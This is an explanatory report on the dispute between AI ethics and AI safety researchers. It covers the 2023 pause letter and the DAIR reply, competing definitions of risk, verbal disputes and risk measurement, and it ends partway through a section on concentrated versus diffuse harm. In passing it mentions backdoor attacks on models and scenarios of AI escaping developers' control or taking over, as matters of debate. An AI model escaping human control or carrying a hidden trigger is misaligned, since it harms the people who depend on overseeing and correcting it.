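# Present harms, catastrophic risk and the meaning of "risk" in disputes about AI

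## The dispute and how to tell what it is about

"AI risk" loosely means the ways artificial intelligence hurts or might hurt people, and researchers who use the term have very different harms in mind. Some think of police arresting a man because software matched his face to the wrong photograph, or of hiring programs that mark down women's applications. Others think of AI systems that become more capable than people, slip out of human control and kill much of humanity, perhaps all of it. Each worry has its own research community. The AI ethics community focuses on fairness, accountability, discrimination, labour and power in the use of AI systems. The AI safety community focuses on keeping increasingly capable AI systems from causing large-scale harm, including through loss of human control.

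AI ethics and AI safety can look like one field from outside. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought they were until 2022, when he took leave from his university to work on safety at the AI company OpenAI. He said in a talk that he then learned the two communities "despise each other". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) repeats the remark in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and calls it exaggerated, though truer than one would like.

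Papers from the AI ethics and AI safety communities have different subjects. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the words that papers from each field use. Bias, fairness, working conditions and the environment come up far more in the ethics papers. Only the safety papers use terms for catastrophic risk (the possibility of a very large loss, such as mass death) and for certain technical faults, such as "backdoor" attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model. These differences don't explain the dispute, since cardiologists and dentists also study different things and get along.

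### The pause letter and the reply

The dispute reached the newspapers in the spring of 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

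The drafters wrote of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization". They also asked about propaganda and the automation of jobs, which are more immediate worries. They did not define "risk" or use the word "extinction", and "existential" appears only in the titles of works in the letter's footnotes.

In a footnote supporting the claim about profound risks, the drafters cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the environmental harm and biases of large language models, AI systems that produce text. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, disliked how the institute had used their work. They responded on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded.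 They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems.

Their list of those harms, given in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, includes the exploitation of workers and theft of data for the profit of a few firms, synthetic media that reproduce oppression and damage the supply of information, and the concentration of power in few hands. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, the four call it dangerous to dwell on "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They argue that such talk leads people to treat software as an agent, when its builders should be held accountable.

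Set side by side, the key terms of the two texts look like this:

| | Future of Life Institute letter | Reply published by DAIR |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | "profound risks to society and humanity" | "worker exploitation and massive data theft", synthetic media, concentrated power |
| When | as laboratories train systems beyond GPT-4 | now: the harms are "real and present" |
| Where it comes from | a race to build "powerful digital minds" that nobody can reliably control | "the acts of people and corporations" |
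| Who suffers | humanity, "our civilization" | workers, people whose data firms took, groups that already face oppression |
| What to do | a pause, shared safety protocols, new regulators | transparency, accountability, an end to exploitative labour practices |

The two texts have more in common than the table suggests. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with several of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real. The institute's drafters objected to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders", a complaint about power that the four could also have made.

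Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell telling journalists that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege". The Future of Life Institute denied ignoring them. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) lists discrimination, misinformation, damage to labour and several other harms that AI of any capacity creates, and describes the two sets of problems as "not mutually exclusive". This is a fair answer to the charge of indifference but a weaker one to the charge of wrong priorities, because the FAQ also explains that the pause would not affect any system already on the market. Present harms, meaning harms that AI systems in use are already causing, come from those systems.

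*Risk and Harm*, a July 2023 conference paper by Gabriele Ferri and Inte Gloerich, treats the two organisations' positions in the exchange as narratives. It contrasts the Future of Life Institute's focus on "existential risk" with DAIR's focus on "ongoing harm" and violations of human rights. Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ferri and Gloerich trace the institute's priorities to longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today. They also found that the organisations disagree about regulation and about whom to hold responsible.

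Their pair of concepts fits the institute's general outlook better than it fits the wording of the letter. It is also slightly lopsided, because it pairs a risk, which may happen, with an ongoing harm, which is already happening. Someone could consistently believe in both, so the labels alone do not yet show a disagreement.

The March letter did not use the word "extinction", but a statement from another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, soon did. On 30 May 2023 the Center called in a single sentence for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, replied in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* that such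 talk distracts the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today".

### The technical definition of risk

Engineers and insurers had a definition of risk long before any of this. In its standard form, risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A harm is a setback to someone's interests, or a violation of their rights, that has occurred or would occur. To turn the combination into a single number, one lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each (p) by the size of the loss it would bring (L), and adds up the results:

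Expected loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + … + (pₙ × Lₙ)

Take two imaginary hazards, and suppose that nobody dies if the accident fails to happen:

- Hazard A, a 90% chance of 100 deaths: 0.9 × 100 = 90 expected deaths.
- Hazard B, a 1-in-100,000 chance of 9 million deaths: 0.00001 × 9,000,000 = 90 expected deaths.

By this measure the two hazards are equal, but the figure for hazard B is harder to work out. Its probability is so small that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, in which case the true figure would be 9 deaths or 900.

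The definition doesn't restrict risk to things that have never happened. If police forces using face recognition arrest the wrong person most months, then a wrongful arrest next month is also a risk, with a probability close to 1. So someone who reserves "risk" for future catastrophes and calls everything else "harm" isn't using the word in its technical sense. Many people depart from that sense. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that industries, regulators and academic disciplines each define both words to suit their own needs.

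### Facts, values and meaning

Two people who argue about "AI risk" might disagree about the probabilities, which is a factual disagreement even if nobody can currently settle it. Häggström regards the reality of existential risk as a core issue between the communities, and he divides it into three questions that can be examined separately: whether it is possible to build a machine far better than any human at whatever it takes to seize control of the world, whether people can do so in the not-too-distant future, and whether such a machine might end up with goals that clash with human welfare unless its makers take great care. He thinks the case for answering yes is good enough that ignoring it would be foolish. Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist whom he quotes, calls the idea of existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

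Häggström and Whittaker expect different futures. If Whittaker is right, money spent on preventing an AI takeover is mostly wasted, and that conclusion doesn't depend on any particular moral theory.

Some factual disputes are also disputes about what counts as evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the opinions of the investor Marc Andreessen with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety. Andreessen complains that arguments for existential risk have no testable content. Yudkowsky describes a specific scenario, an AI escaping from its developers' control, and considers it testable. The two would give different probabilities for a catastrophe, and they also disagree about what kind of claim should be considered as evidence for one.

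Two people who accept the same probabilities and death tolls can still disagree about which loss to prevent first, because their values differ. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe AI safety's research agenda as mainly utilitarian, aimed at protecting the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations. They see prioritarian or egalitarian values in AI ethics. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and egalitarians care how evenly benefits and burdens are distributed.

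Suppose the 100 deaths under hazard A would all fall on a minority that the police already mistreat, while the deaths under hazard B would be spread evenly across the population. A utilitarian who counts only expected deaths still has no reason to prefer one hazard to the other, but an egalitarian may well have one without making any mistake in the arithmetic.

In practice, people mix factual claims with value judgments. Hinton, quoted by Häggström, has said that the prospect of much smarter machines replacing humans is "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", though he adds that these are happening now and need urgent attention. "More serious" could mean that the expected loss is larger, given Hinton's forecast, or that the end of human control is a worse kind of loss, person for person. A critic has to know which Hinton means, because evidence about AI progress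 bears on the forecast but very little on the moral ranking.

A dispute can also be verbal, meaning that it exists only because the parties use a word differently. They agree about what will happen and how bad it would be, and differ only over what to call it. Bristow and colleagues record a likely source of such disputes in their glossary. Safety researchers use "existential risk" for the risk of human extinction, while researchers in AI ethics use "existential" more broadly, for risks to the existence of particular individuals or communities. One person can say that AI already poses existential risks in the broad sense, another can deny it in the narrow sense, and both may be right.

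### Chalmers's elimination test

*Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, discusses how to tell a verbal dispute from a real one. A rough first check is to ask whether the parties would still disagree if they gave the disputed word the same meaning. People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet mostly know the same facts about Pluto, and once they share a definition of "planet" they have nothing left to argue about. People who argue over whether Lee Harvey Oswald killed Kennedy would still disagree after settling on a definition of "killed".

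The check is hard to use in the middle of an argument, since each side tends to think its own definition is the correct one. Chalmers's better method is to take the word away altogether. It goes like this:

1. Bar the disputed word. Neither party may use it, or smuggle it back in through a synonym.
2. Look for a sentence, in the vocabulary that remains, on which the parties still disagree. The new disagreement must not itself turn on the meaning of some other word, and it must be part of what they were arguing about to begin with.
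3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, the dispute was about the word.

Suppose two neighbours are arguing over whether their street is safe, and they try to continue without using the word "safe". The first says that there has not been a burglary in ten years, and the second agrees. The second says that drivers come round the corner much too fast, and the first agrees. They have nothing left to dispute, so they were only arguing about the word "safe". If one had claimed that the traffic injures a child every year, and the other that it never has, avoiding the word would have revealed a factual disagreement.

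Suppose two researchers argue over the sentence "GPT-4 poses an existential risk", which Ana accepts and Ben rejects. They then try to explain their views without using the phrase "existential risk". Ana says that companies could use GPT-4 to do the work of illustrators, and that a whole community of them could lose its living. Ben agrees. He says that GPT-4 could not wipe out humanity, which Ana never thought it could. Since they agree on both points, their dispute was verbal.

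Ana and Ben then discuss the AI systems of the next thirty years, still without using the banned phrase. Ben thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that such systems will kill everyone. Ana thinks the chance is below one in a million. They disagree about how likely this outcome is, and they would still disagree however they defined the phrase.

Chalmers's test separates disputes about words from all the others, but it does not sort the others into factual and evaluative ones. A further question can do that. Let Ana and Ben accept the same forecast for the sake of argument, say a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, and the same account of who is losing work today. Then ask them how to divide a budget between the two problems. If their answers now match, their quarrel was over the forecast. If Ana still wants most of the money for people who are losing their livelihoods and Ben wants most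 of it for preventing extinction, they probably disagree about values as well. (Probably, because they might instead disagree about which problem money can do more to solve, which is a factual question again.)

Barring a word does not always work as a test, because some words are so basic that people cannot state their disagreement without them. "Ought" may be one of these, and for such a word the failure to find a substitute sentence proves little. "Risk" does not have this problem, since people can talk about probabilities, losses and who bears them. A dispute about a word can also matter in practice. When a law or a grant programme applies only to what people count as an AI risk, the parties have a practical reason to argue about what the word ought to mean. Chalmers accepts that such questions can be serious, and he reserves the name "mere verbal dispute" for cases in which nothing important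 depends on the usage.

### People who belong to neither camp, or to both

Most actual researchers fit into two camps less neatly than Ana and Ben do. Bristow and colleagues call the division a false binary. The stereotypical AI ethicist worries about social harms, traces them to social causes, thinks the excitement over AI is unjustified and rejects longtermism. The stereotypical safety researcher worries about extinction, sees it as a technical problem, thinks the excitement is justified and accepts longtermism. But these are separate questions, and people answer them in combinations that fit neither stereotype. For example, someone can expect very powerful AI soon and fear most the power it will give to the companies that own it.

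Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, is hard to place in either camp. The pause letter cited a paper she co-wrote on AI as a contributor to existential risk. According to Fox Business, the paper argued that existing AI could already influence decisions about dangers such as climate change and nuclear war. Dori-Hacohen said AI need not reach human-level intelligence to make these dangers worse. Yet she criticised how the institute had used her work and complained that important risks short of existential ones get too little attention.

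Some people belong to neither community. Oldenburg and Papyshev distinguish three dominant narratives about AI risk: the two familiar ones and that of the accelerationists, who want to unleash AI as a transformative force. Bristow and colleagues mention security professionals, open-source developers and regulators, among others, and observe that concern about uncontrollable AI exists on both the political left and right.

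The objection has limits. Bristow and colleagues drew the stereotypes largely from the press, personal blogs and social media, where the most outspoken members of any group account for much of what is said. They did not count how many researchers hold mixed views, and they knew of no comprehensive map of opinion. They also accept that the disagreement is real. They say that the probability of AI escaping human control is arguably one of its roots, and they regard the difference in values as independent of that. The objection is therefore a good reason not to infer everything a researcher believes from the community they work in, but it is still worth asking what the two communities disagree about.

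Bristow and colleagues point out that "ethics" is a misleading name for one side, since longtermism is itself a position in ethics. "Safety" is an equally misleading name for the other, since a person whom the police wrongly arrest because of a computer's output also has a safety problem. They also object to "near-term" and "long-term", because discrimination will be around for a long time and a failure to control AI could do serious damage within a decade. Häggström would drop both of those terms entirely, because many experts' forecasts of the time until the critical breakthrough have shrunk from decades to years.

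People in the field still recognise the names "AI ethics" and "AI safety", which do little harm as labels for research communities. A researcher can belong to both communities and need not fit the stereotype of either. "Present harms" and "catastrophic risk" can replace "near-term" and "long-term" without implying anything about dates. This report uses "existential risk" in its narrower sense, for risks to humanity as a whole, except where a particular author uses it differently.

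## Value judgments in every measure of risk

To calculate risk as probability times loss, people must first decide which losses to count and, usually, what to divide them by. These decisions can reverse the result, so two people using the same accurate accident records can honestly disagree about whether an industry has become more dangerous.

American coal mining is a good example, which the psychologist Paul Slovic (1997), in *The Risk Game*, takes from the risk analysts Richard Wilson and Edmund Crouch. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell a great deal, while accidental deaths per employee rose slightly. Nobody had miscounted. Fischhoff, in *Risk*, a 1989 guide to risk controversies for the US National Research Council, puts the difference down to productivity. Each miner was producing much more coal, and a simple identity connects the two measures:

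Deaths per employee = deaths per ton × tons per employee

In an invented example, deaths per million tons of coal fall from 2 to 1, while the coal that a thousand miners dig in a year rises from 1 million tons to 2.2 million. Annual deaths per thousand miners then rise from 2 (2 × 1) to 2.2 (1 × 2.2). Mining has become a slightly more dangerous job even though coal has become safer to produce.

Crouch and Wilson thought that deaths per ton was the better measure from a national point of view, given that the country needs a certain amount of coal. They thought a labour leader might care more about deaths per employee. The national argument for deaths per ton depends on the assumption that the country needs that much coal, so someone who thinks it should burn less has no particular reason to divide by tons.

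### The same arithmetic with face recognition

Now take an invented police force that uses face recognition. Over five years its software gets better and its officers use it much more:

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 1 million | 10 million |
| Wrongful matches per million searches | 10 | 4 |
| Wrongful matches in total | 10 | 40 |

The company that sells the software can truthfully say that its error rate has fallen by 60%, while a defence lawyer can point out that the police are now looking for four times as many people by mistake.

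If the company and the lawyer are arguing only about whether the system has become "riskier", they can drop the word, as in Chalmers's elimination test, and they will find that they agree on every figure in the table. But suppose the city council has to decide whether to renew the contract. The company will point out that ten times as many searches probably solve more crimes, so the city gets more benefit for each mistake. The lawyer will answer that the forty people with mistaken matches did not agree to this exchange and may not benefit from it. The company and the lawyer still disagree about which figure should guide the council, and they can say so without using the word "risk".

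The same thing can happen with catastrophic risk. Developers might halve the chance that any one AI system escapes human control, from 2 in a million to 1 in a million, while increasing the number of systems they run from 100 to 1,000. If the systems fail independently, the chance that at least one escapes would rise from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 1,000. An engineer who reports progress per system and a critic who says that the world has become more dangerous would both be right.

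The way a risk is presented affects how people judge it, even when they agree on the figure. "99.9996% of searches produce no wrongful match" sounds better than "four wrongful matches per million searches", though both describe the same rate. Slovic describes an experiment in which researchers asked people to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Of those who read the odds of surviving for various periods, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the same odds as chances of dying. The effect was as strong for physicians as for anyone else.

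### What a count of deaths assumes

Deaths look like the easiest harm to measure, since people rarely dispute whether someone is dead. Yet the National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process* lists nine ways to measure the risk of death, including deaths per million people in the population, per million people within a given distance of the source, per facility, and per million dollars of product. Anyone who picks a measure accepts some assumptions along with it:

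| Measure | What its user assumes |
|---|---|
| Number of deaths | A death at 20 matters as much as a death at 80, and a sudden death as much as one after a long and painful illness |
| Loss of life expectancy | The deaths of young people matter more, because they had more years left |
| Deaths per ton | Society needs the product, and the aim is to get it with fewer deaths |
| Deaths per employee | What matters is the danger to each worker, however much the workers produce |
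| Average deaths per year | A steady toll is as bad as a rare disaster with the same average |
| Lost working time (for illness) | The health of people without paid jobs has no value |

When victims differ in age, the ranking of two risks can depend on whether we count deaths or years of life lost. Suppose a machine kills ten workers who would each have lived another 60 years, and a drug kills thirty patients who would each have lived another 12. The drug causes three times as many deaths, but the machine takes away more years of life, 600 against 360.

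A plain count also leaves out consent. When a motorcyclist hits a pedestrian and both die, the count is two, although only one of them chose to ride a motorcycle. The count leaves out who benefits, too, so the death of someone who profited from a dangerous factory counts the same as the death of a neighbour who only breathed its smoke. Slovic argues that treating deaths as equal is also a value judgment. Some people will think it is exactly right, and it may be a very good judgment, but accident statistics can't establish that.

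### Why defining risk is a political choice

Many of the important decisions come before anyone chooses a measure. Fischhoff starts with the boundaries of the hazard. Lead in the environment may seem worth worrying about even when lead solder in tuna cans, which is part of it, does not. Wrongful arrests after face-recognition searches may look like a small problem in policing, but like part of a large one when grouped with biased hiring software and mistaken refusals of welfare benefits. "AI catastrophe" is also a grouping. It can include an engineered pandemic, an accidental war and a machine takeover, which have different causes and may need different remedies.

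Anyone measuring risk must also choose which kinds of harm to include. Fischhoff points out that a definition that counts only one kind of harm favours technologies that cause many kinds. A regulator that counts only deaths leaves out most discrimination, while one that counts only the rights violations AI systems have already caused gives a score of zero to a system that might kill millions next year. Either definition would settle the AI dispute in one side's favour before anyone had collected any data.

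A dispute in Chester, Pennsylvania, shows how much a risk assessment can depend on the question it is meant to answer. Chester was a largely low-income, African American city of about 40,000 people that already had two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and several other hazardous sites. When a company wanted to add a soil decontamination plant, the state's environmental agency offered to estimate the extra health risk from that plant. According to the National Academies, community representatives objected that the city already had more than its share of toxic exposures. The regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency then agreed to assess Chester's pollution as a whole, including how the hazards interact. Either assessment could have been scientifically sound, but the state's could have found a small added risk in a city where the total risk was large. An auditor of hiring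 software faces the same choice between assessing one new program alone and assessing it together with the dozen others that applicants may already face.

Fischhoff treats the choice of a definition of risk as a political question about what a society should be concerned about. The choice can affect how much money each safety measure gets and who has power over the decision. Slovic writes that "defining risk is thus an exercise in power", because whoever controls the definition largely controls which solution will look rational. But Fischhoff says people often inherit a definition from their scientific discipline, or from the limits of an agency's jurisdiction, without thinking about the alternatives.

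### Experts, the public and two conceptions of risk

Slovic's research suggests that experts and the public often disagree about a technology mainly because they judge risk by different criteria, although experts tend to assume that the public has misjudged the numbers. Experts tend to equate risk with expected mortality, while the public also considers whether a hazard inspires dread, whether people can control it, how fairly its harms are distributed, whether it could cause a catastrophe and how it might affect future generations.

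Some of the evidence comes from studies by Slovic and colleagues that Fischhoff summarises. When experts rated the "risk" of various technologies on an undefined scale, their numbers were close to the deaths in a typical year. Laypeople gave fairly similar numbers when asked to estimate deaths in an average year. But when asked about "risk", they gave quite different answers, which seemed to combine their estimates of deaths with factors such as catastrophic potential and fairness.

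Replacing "risk" with "deaths per year" removes much of the disagreement. Some remains because the two groups also disagreed about how catastrophic certain technologies, including nuclear power, could be, and that is partly a question of fact.

Both sides of the AI dispute include experts, so it doesn't divide neatly into experts and the public. Slovic's list of the public's concerns about risk supports both sides. Dread, catastrophic potential and the interests of future generations are reasons to worry about losing control of AI. Fairness is a reason to worry about discrimination, and lack of control over one's own exposure is a reason to worry about both. Someone who accepted the whole list could therefore still be unsure which side to support.

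Some differences over "risk" are easy to clear up, because people need only say which meaning of the word they are using. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists several technical meanings, among them an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its statistical expectation value. In the police example, these four would be a wrongful match, the software, 4 in a million, and 40 a year.

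The philosopher Paul Thompson and the sociologist Wesley Dean think there is also a deeper kind of difference. *Competing Conceptions of Risk* (Thompson and Dean 1996) distinguishes a concept, which all speakers of a language share, from a definition, which someone lays down for a particular purpose, and from a conception, which is a more general view of what the concept involves. Two people can misunderstand "the peasants are revolting" because "revolting" has two meanings. Two scholars of revolution who disagree about whether a revolt has to involve weapons may have a bigger problem if their definitions come from different views of how to study society. Stipulating a definition helps the first pair much more than the second.

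Thompson and Dean describe two conceptions of risk, as the ends of a continuum:

- A probabilist thinks that probability is the essence of risk. Whether people accepted a risk voluntarily may strongly affect how they feel about it, but it is no more part of the risk than colour is part of what makes something an eye.
- A contextualist thinks that "risk" is more like "game". Many games have opponents, time limits or rules for winning, but no one of these features is essential to being a game. Likewise probability, consent, intention and familiarity can all matter to risk, and which of them matters most depends on the situation.

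Few people hold either view in its pure form. Slovic sides with the contextualists and extends the comparison, arguing that people have to negotiate the rules of the "risk game" for each problem, and that the people affected by the decision should take part.

The two conceptions can lead to different investigations. If an employer puts monitoring software on its workers' computers, a probabilist will ask how often the software makes mistakes and how much harm they do. A contextualist might first ask whether the workers had any choice. Thompson and Dean note that the probability of harm may be largely irrelevant when someone has imposed a risk by coercion, at least in some legal settings. The reply to the pause letter, which complains about exploited workers and stolen data, fits the contextualist conception more naturally than the probabilist one.

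A probabilist could object that the contextualist has only given the name "risk" to several other things that matter, such as consent and fairness, and that separate names would be clearer. They often would be, but what an official's "risk assessment" has to cover can still depend on how "risk" is defined, as can the scope of a law or a grant programme.

### The case for objectivity

Slovic comes close to saying that risk is whatever people decide to call risk. He accepts that danger is real but says that risk is "socially constructed" and that there is no objective risk, since even a nuclear engineer's estimate depends on a model full of assumptions.

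A good reply is that values guide the choice of what to measure but do not determine the result. Someone buying a sofa may measure its width if they are worried about the doorway, or its weight if they are worried about the stairs, but their worry changes neither measurement. Similarly, the invented police force had 40 wrongful matches in year 5, even if the mayor would prefer 10. Thompson and Dean concede that once people have chosen the outcomes of interest, even a strong contextualist may regard risk assessment as fact-finding.

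Estimates can also be factually wrong. In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1991) gives the example of Maxey Flats, a site in Kentucky for burying radioactive waste. In 1962, geologists calculated that plutonium there would take 24,000 years to move half an inch. Ten years after the site opened, plutonium turned up two miles away. The experts' error does not support the view that all estimates are equally good, because the distance the plutonium moved did not depend on anyone's values.

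Measurement can also reveal bad priorities. Shrader-Frechette quotes a comparison of proposed rules for coke ovens, which would have cost $5 million per steelworker's life saved, with an unfunded national programme of Pap smears, which would have saved women's lives for less than $100,000 each. For the price of saving one steelworker, the programme could have saved at least fifty women. Someone may still have a reason to protect the steelworker first, perhaps because an employer is imposing the danger, but they should know that they are giving up fifty lives to do it, and they need the numbers to know that.

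Shrader-Frechette argues for a position between two extremes. She places cultural relativists, such as the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, at one end. As she reads them, they reduce risk to a social construct and hold that any view of it can be justified. She replies that "constructs don't kill people", whereas faulty reactors do. At the other end she places "naive positivists", such as the engineers Chauncey Starr and Chris Whipple, who in her reading think that experts can identify and estimate risks without making any value judgments.

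To explain what positivists miss, she separates three kinds of values. Assessors act on bias values when they deliberately misread or omit data, which they can and should avoid doing. Contextual values come from an assessor's circumstances, such as a tight budget that forces them to reuse old accident data, and are hard to avoid in practice. Methodological values are impossible to avoid, because nobody can collect data without deciding which data to collect and how to interpret them. Positivists are therefore right to condemn deliberate bias but wrong to think that an honest assessor's work is free of values.

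Her alternative is "scientific proceduralism". Assessors should test their theories of risk by how well these explain and predict events, then submit their evaluations to criticism from other scientists and from the laypeople the risk is likely to affect. An evaluation that survives is objective in a modest sense, though it may still be wrong.

Thompson and Dean think she is unfair to both extremes. Starr's best-known work depended on the difference between voluntary and involuntary risks, so values had a place in it, and Douglas and Wildavsky did not deny that there are facts about danger. But her middle position does not depend on who holds the extreme views. Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion without the labels. He argues that risk is both "fact-laden and value-laden", and that the task is to find out which parts of a statement about risk are factual and which are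 value judgments.

Hansson (2005) observes that researchers who study risk perception commonly call people's own ratings "subjective risk" and the calculated expected loss "objective risk". He objects that weighting harms by their probability is morally controversial. The imaginary hazards A and B had the same expected loss, but they may not be equally bad.

Shrader-Frechette's middle position seems right for AI, though it helps more with some harms than with others. An assessor who forecasts 40 wrongful matches can compare the forecast with next year's records. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way, so assessors of that risk have to rely more on criticism and less on prediction.

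### Could risk management settle the AI dispute?

Companies often face very different dangers at once. A chemical manufacturer may have to prevent a spill this month and also prepare for climate policy that would make its whole business unworkable. If different executives raise these problems, competent managers will plan for both. A 2023 proposal would apply the same approach to AI ethics and AI safety, in the hope that a shared method would let the two communities argue more productively.

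Risk managers usually use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. A tentative matrix for AI lists discrimination as extremely likely but lower in overall impact than extinction, and runaway AI that destroys humanity as unlikely but very high in impact. Managers then choose one of four responses to each hazard: tolerate it, treat it (make changes that reduce it), transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer, or terminate the activity that causes it. The pause letter called for a temporary form of termination. Someone could also accept that extinction is possible and decide to tolerate the risk for now.

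This approach would probably settle some of the dispute. The matrix can include both hazards, so neither side could dismiss the other's concern just by pointing to its own. People would have to state how likely they think an event is, which would make it harder to avoid the question with words like "real" and "speculative". Where both sides already care about a harm, such as wrongful arrests, ordinary methods could establish which remedy prevents more of them for the same money.

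But somebody has to fill in the matrix. Ben, from the earlier example, thought there was a one-in-ten chance that AI would kill everyone, and he would not agree to enter that as "unlikely". Ana put the chance below one in a million and might leave the row out altogether. A matrix can record a factual disagreement this large, but it can't resolve it.

The choice of scale also affects the ranking. Suppose a committee scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Extinction gets 1 × 5 = 5 and discrimination gets 5 × 3 = 15, so discrimination ranks first. Suppose another committee uses actual quantities and puts the chance of an extinction that kills 8 billion people at one in a thousand. The expected loss is 8 million lives, so discrimination can rank first only if the committee judges it worse than 8 million deaths. The two committees could agree on every fact and still produce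 opposite rankings. On the first committee's scale, the largest impact can count for only five times as much as the smallest. The second committee has to decide what fraction of a death an unfair job rejection is equivalent to, and risk management does not supply that figure.

Corporate methods also assume an organisation whose losses matter and whose managers may decide which risks to tolerate. A company can reduce its own exposure by transferring a risk to its customers, but society as a whole has nobody to transfer the risk to. If an AI company tolerates a small chance of disaster, most of the people who would suffer had no say in the decision. Some critics regard the whole practice of putting numbers on isolated risks as political. They are unlikely to accept a risk matrix as neutral, particularly if they suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to influence regulation.

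The method would be more useful if the two communities filled in separate matrices and compared them. If they disagreed about how likely an event was, they could look for evidence. If they agreed on its likelihood but not its impact, they could ask whether they expected different consequences or judged the same consequences differently. If only one matrix included an item, they would have to discuss whether the other community had left it out because it seemed too unlikely or because they did not consider it a risk at all.

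## Harm concentrated on a few and harm spread over many

A risk matrix gives each hazard one score for impact, which leaves out how the harm is distributed. Two hazards with the same expected number of deaths can differ in whether they threaten a few people or everyone, and in whether the deaths happen one at a time or all at once.

People usually call a harm concentrated when it falls on a few people or one group, and diffuse when it, or the probability of it, is spread over many. Discriminatory policing is concentrated in this sense, and human extinction is as diffuse as a harm can be. But harm can also be concentrated in one event. In that sense extinction is the more concentrated harm, because it might happen in a single incident, while police discriminate in thousands of separate stops and arrests.

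| | Many separate incidents | One incident |
|---|---|---|
| Falls on a few people or one group | Discriminatory policing | An explosion that destroys one village |
| Spreads over nearly everyone | Road accidents | Human extinction |

People react differently to deaths depending on whether they happen in one event or many. In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson compares a train accident that killed 155 people at Kaprun, Austria, with the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in 2010. The country held two days of national mourning for the train passengers, and the regional governor called the accident a catastrophe. Few people would use that word for the year's road deaths, although there were more than three times as many.

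### Individual risk and societal risk

Engineers measure the two kinds of concentration separately. Individual risk is the probability that a hazard kills a particular person, usually within a year. Societal risk is how often accidents of various sizes happen, whoever the victims are. The economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, explain that regulators can limit both. Limiting individual risk promotes equality because it prevents anyone from bearing too much of the danger. A limit on societal risk restricts how often accidents of a given size may happen.

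The usual way to show societal risk is a frequency-number diagram. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives the frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. Both axes normally go up by a factor of ten at each step. Here are some points on the curve for an imaginary chemical plant, along with two limits that a regulator might set:

| Deaths (N) | Accidents at the plant that kill N or more | Limit with a slope of 1 | Limit with a slope of 2 |
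|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 10 years | once in 10 years | once in 10 years |
| 10 | once in 100 years | once in 100 years | once in 1,000 years |
| 100 | once in 1,000 years | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years |

The plant only just meets the gentler limit and breaks the steeper one. A slope of 1 requires accidents that kill ten times as many people to be ten times rarer, and a slope of 2 requires them to be a hundred times rarer. Rheinberger and Treich read any slope above 1 as a sign that the regulator is averse to catastrophes. They also complain that such limits have little theory behind them.

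A hazard can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Suppose the regulator uses the societal limit with a slope of 1 and also allows nobody a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. A farmer who lives alone beside the plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying each year, which is ten times the individual limit, but one death in a thousand years is far below the societal limit. Now take a town of 50,000 people where an explosion would kill everybody, once in 100,000 years on average. Each resident's risk is a tenth of the individual limit, but the societal limit allows an accident of that size only once in 500,000 years.

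Regulators could plot wrongful arrests on the same kind of diagram. Police mostly arrest people one at a time, so the curve would start very high and drop steeply. A hazard that can only kill everyone or no one would give a very low line, which would be flat because accidents that kill at least one person would be exactly as frequent as those that kill at least 8 billion. Everyone would also face the same individual risk from it.

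### Keeney's theorem

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that, under certain assumptions, a preference for distributing risk equally conflicts with a preference for a low chance of catastrophe.

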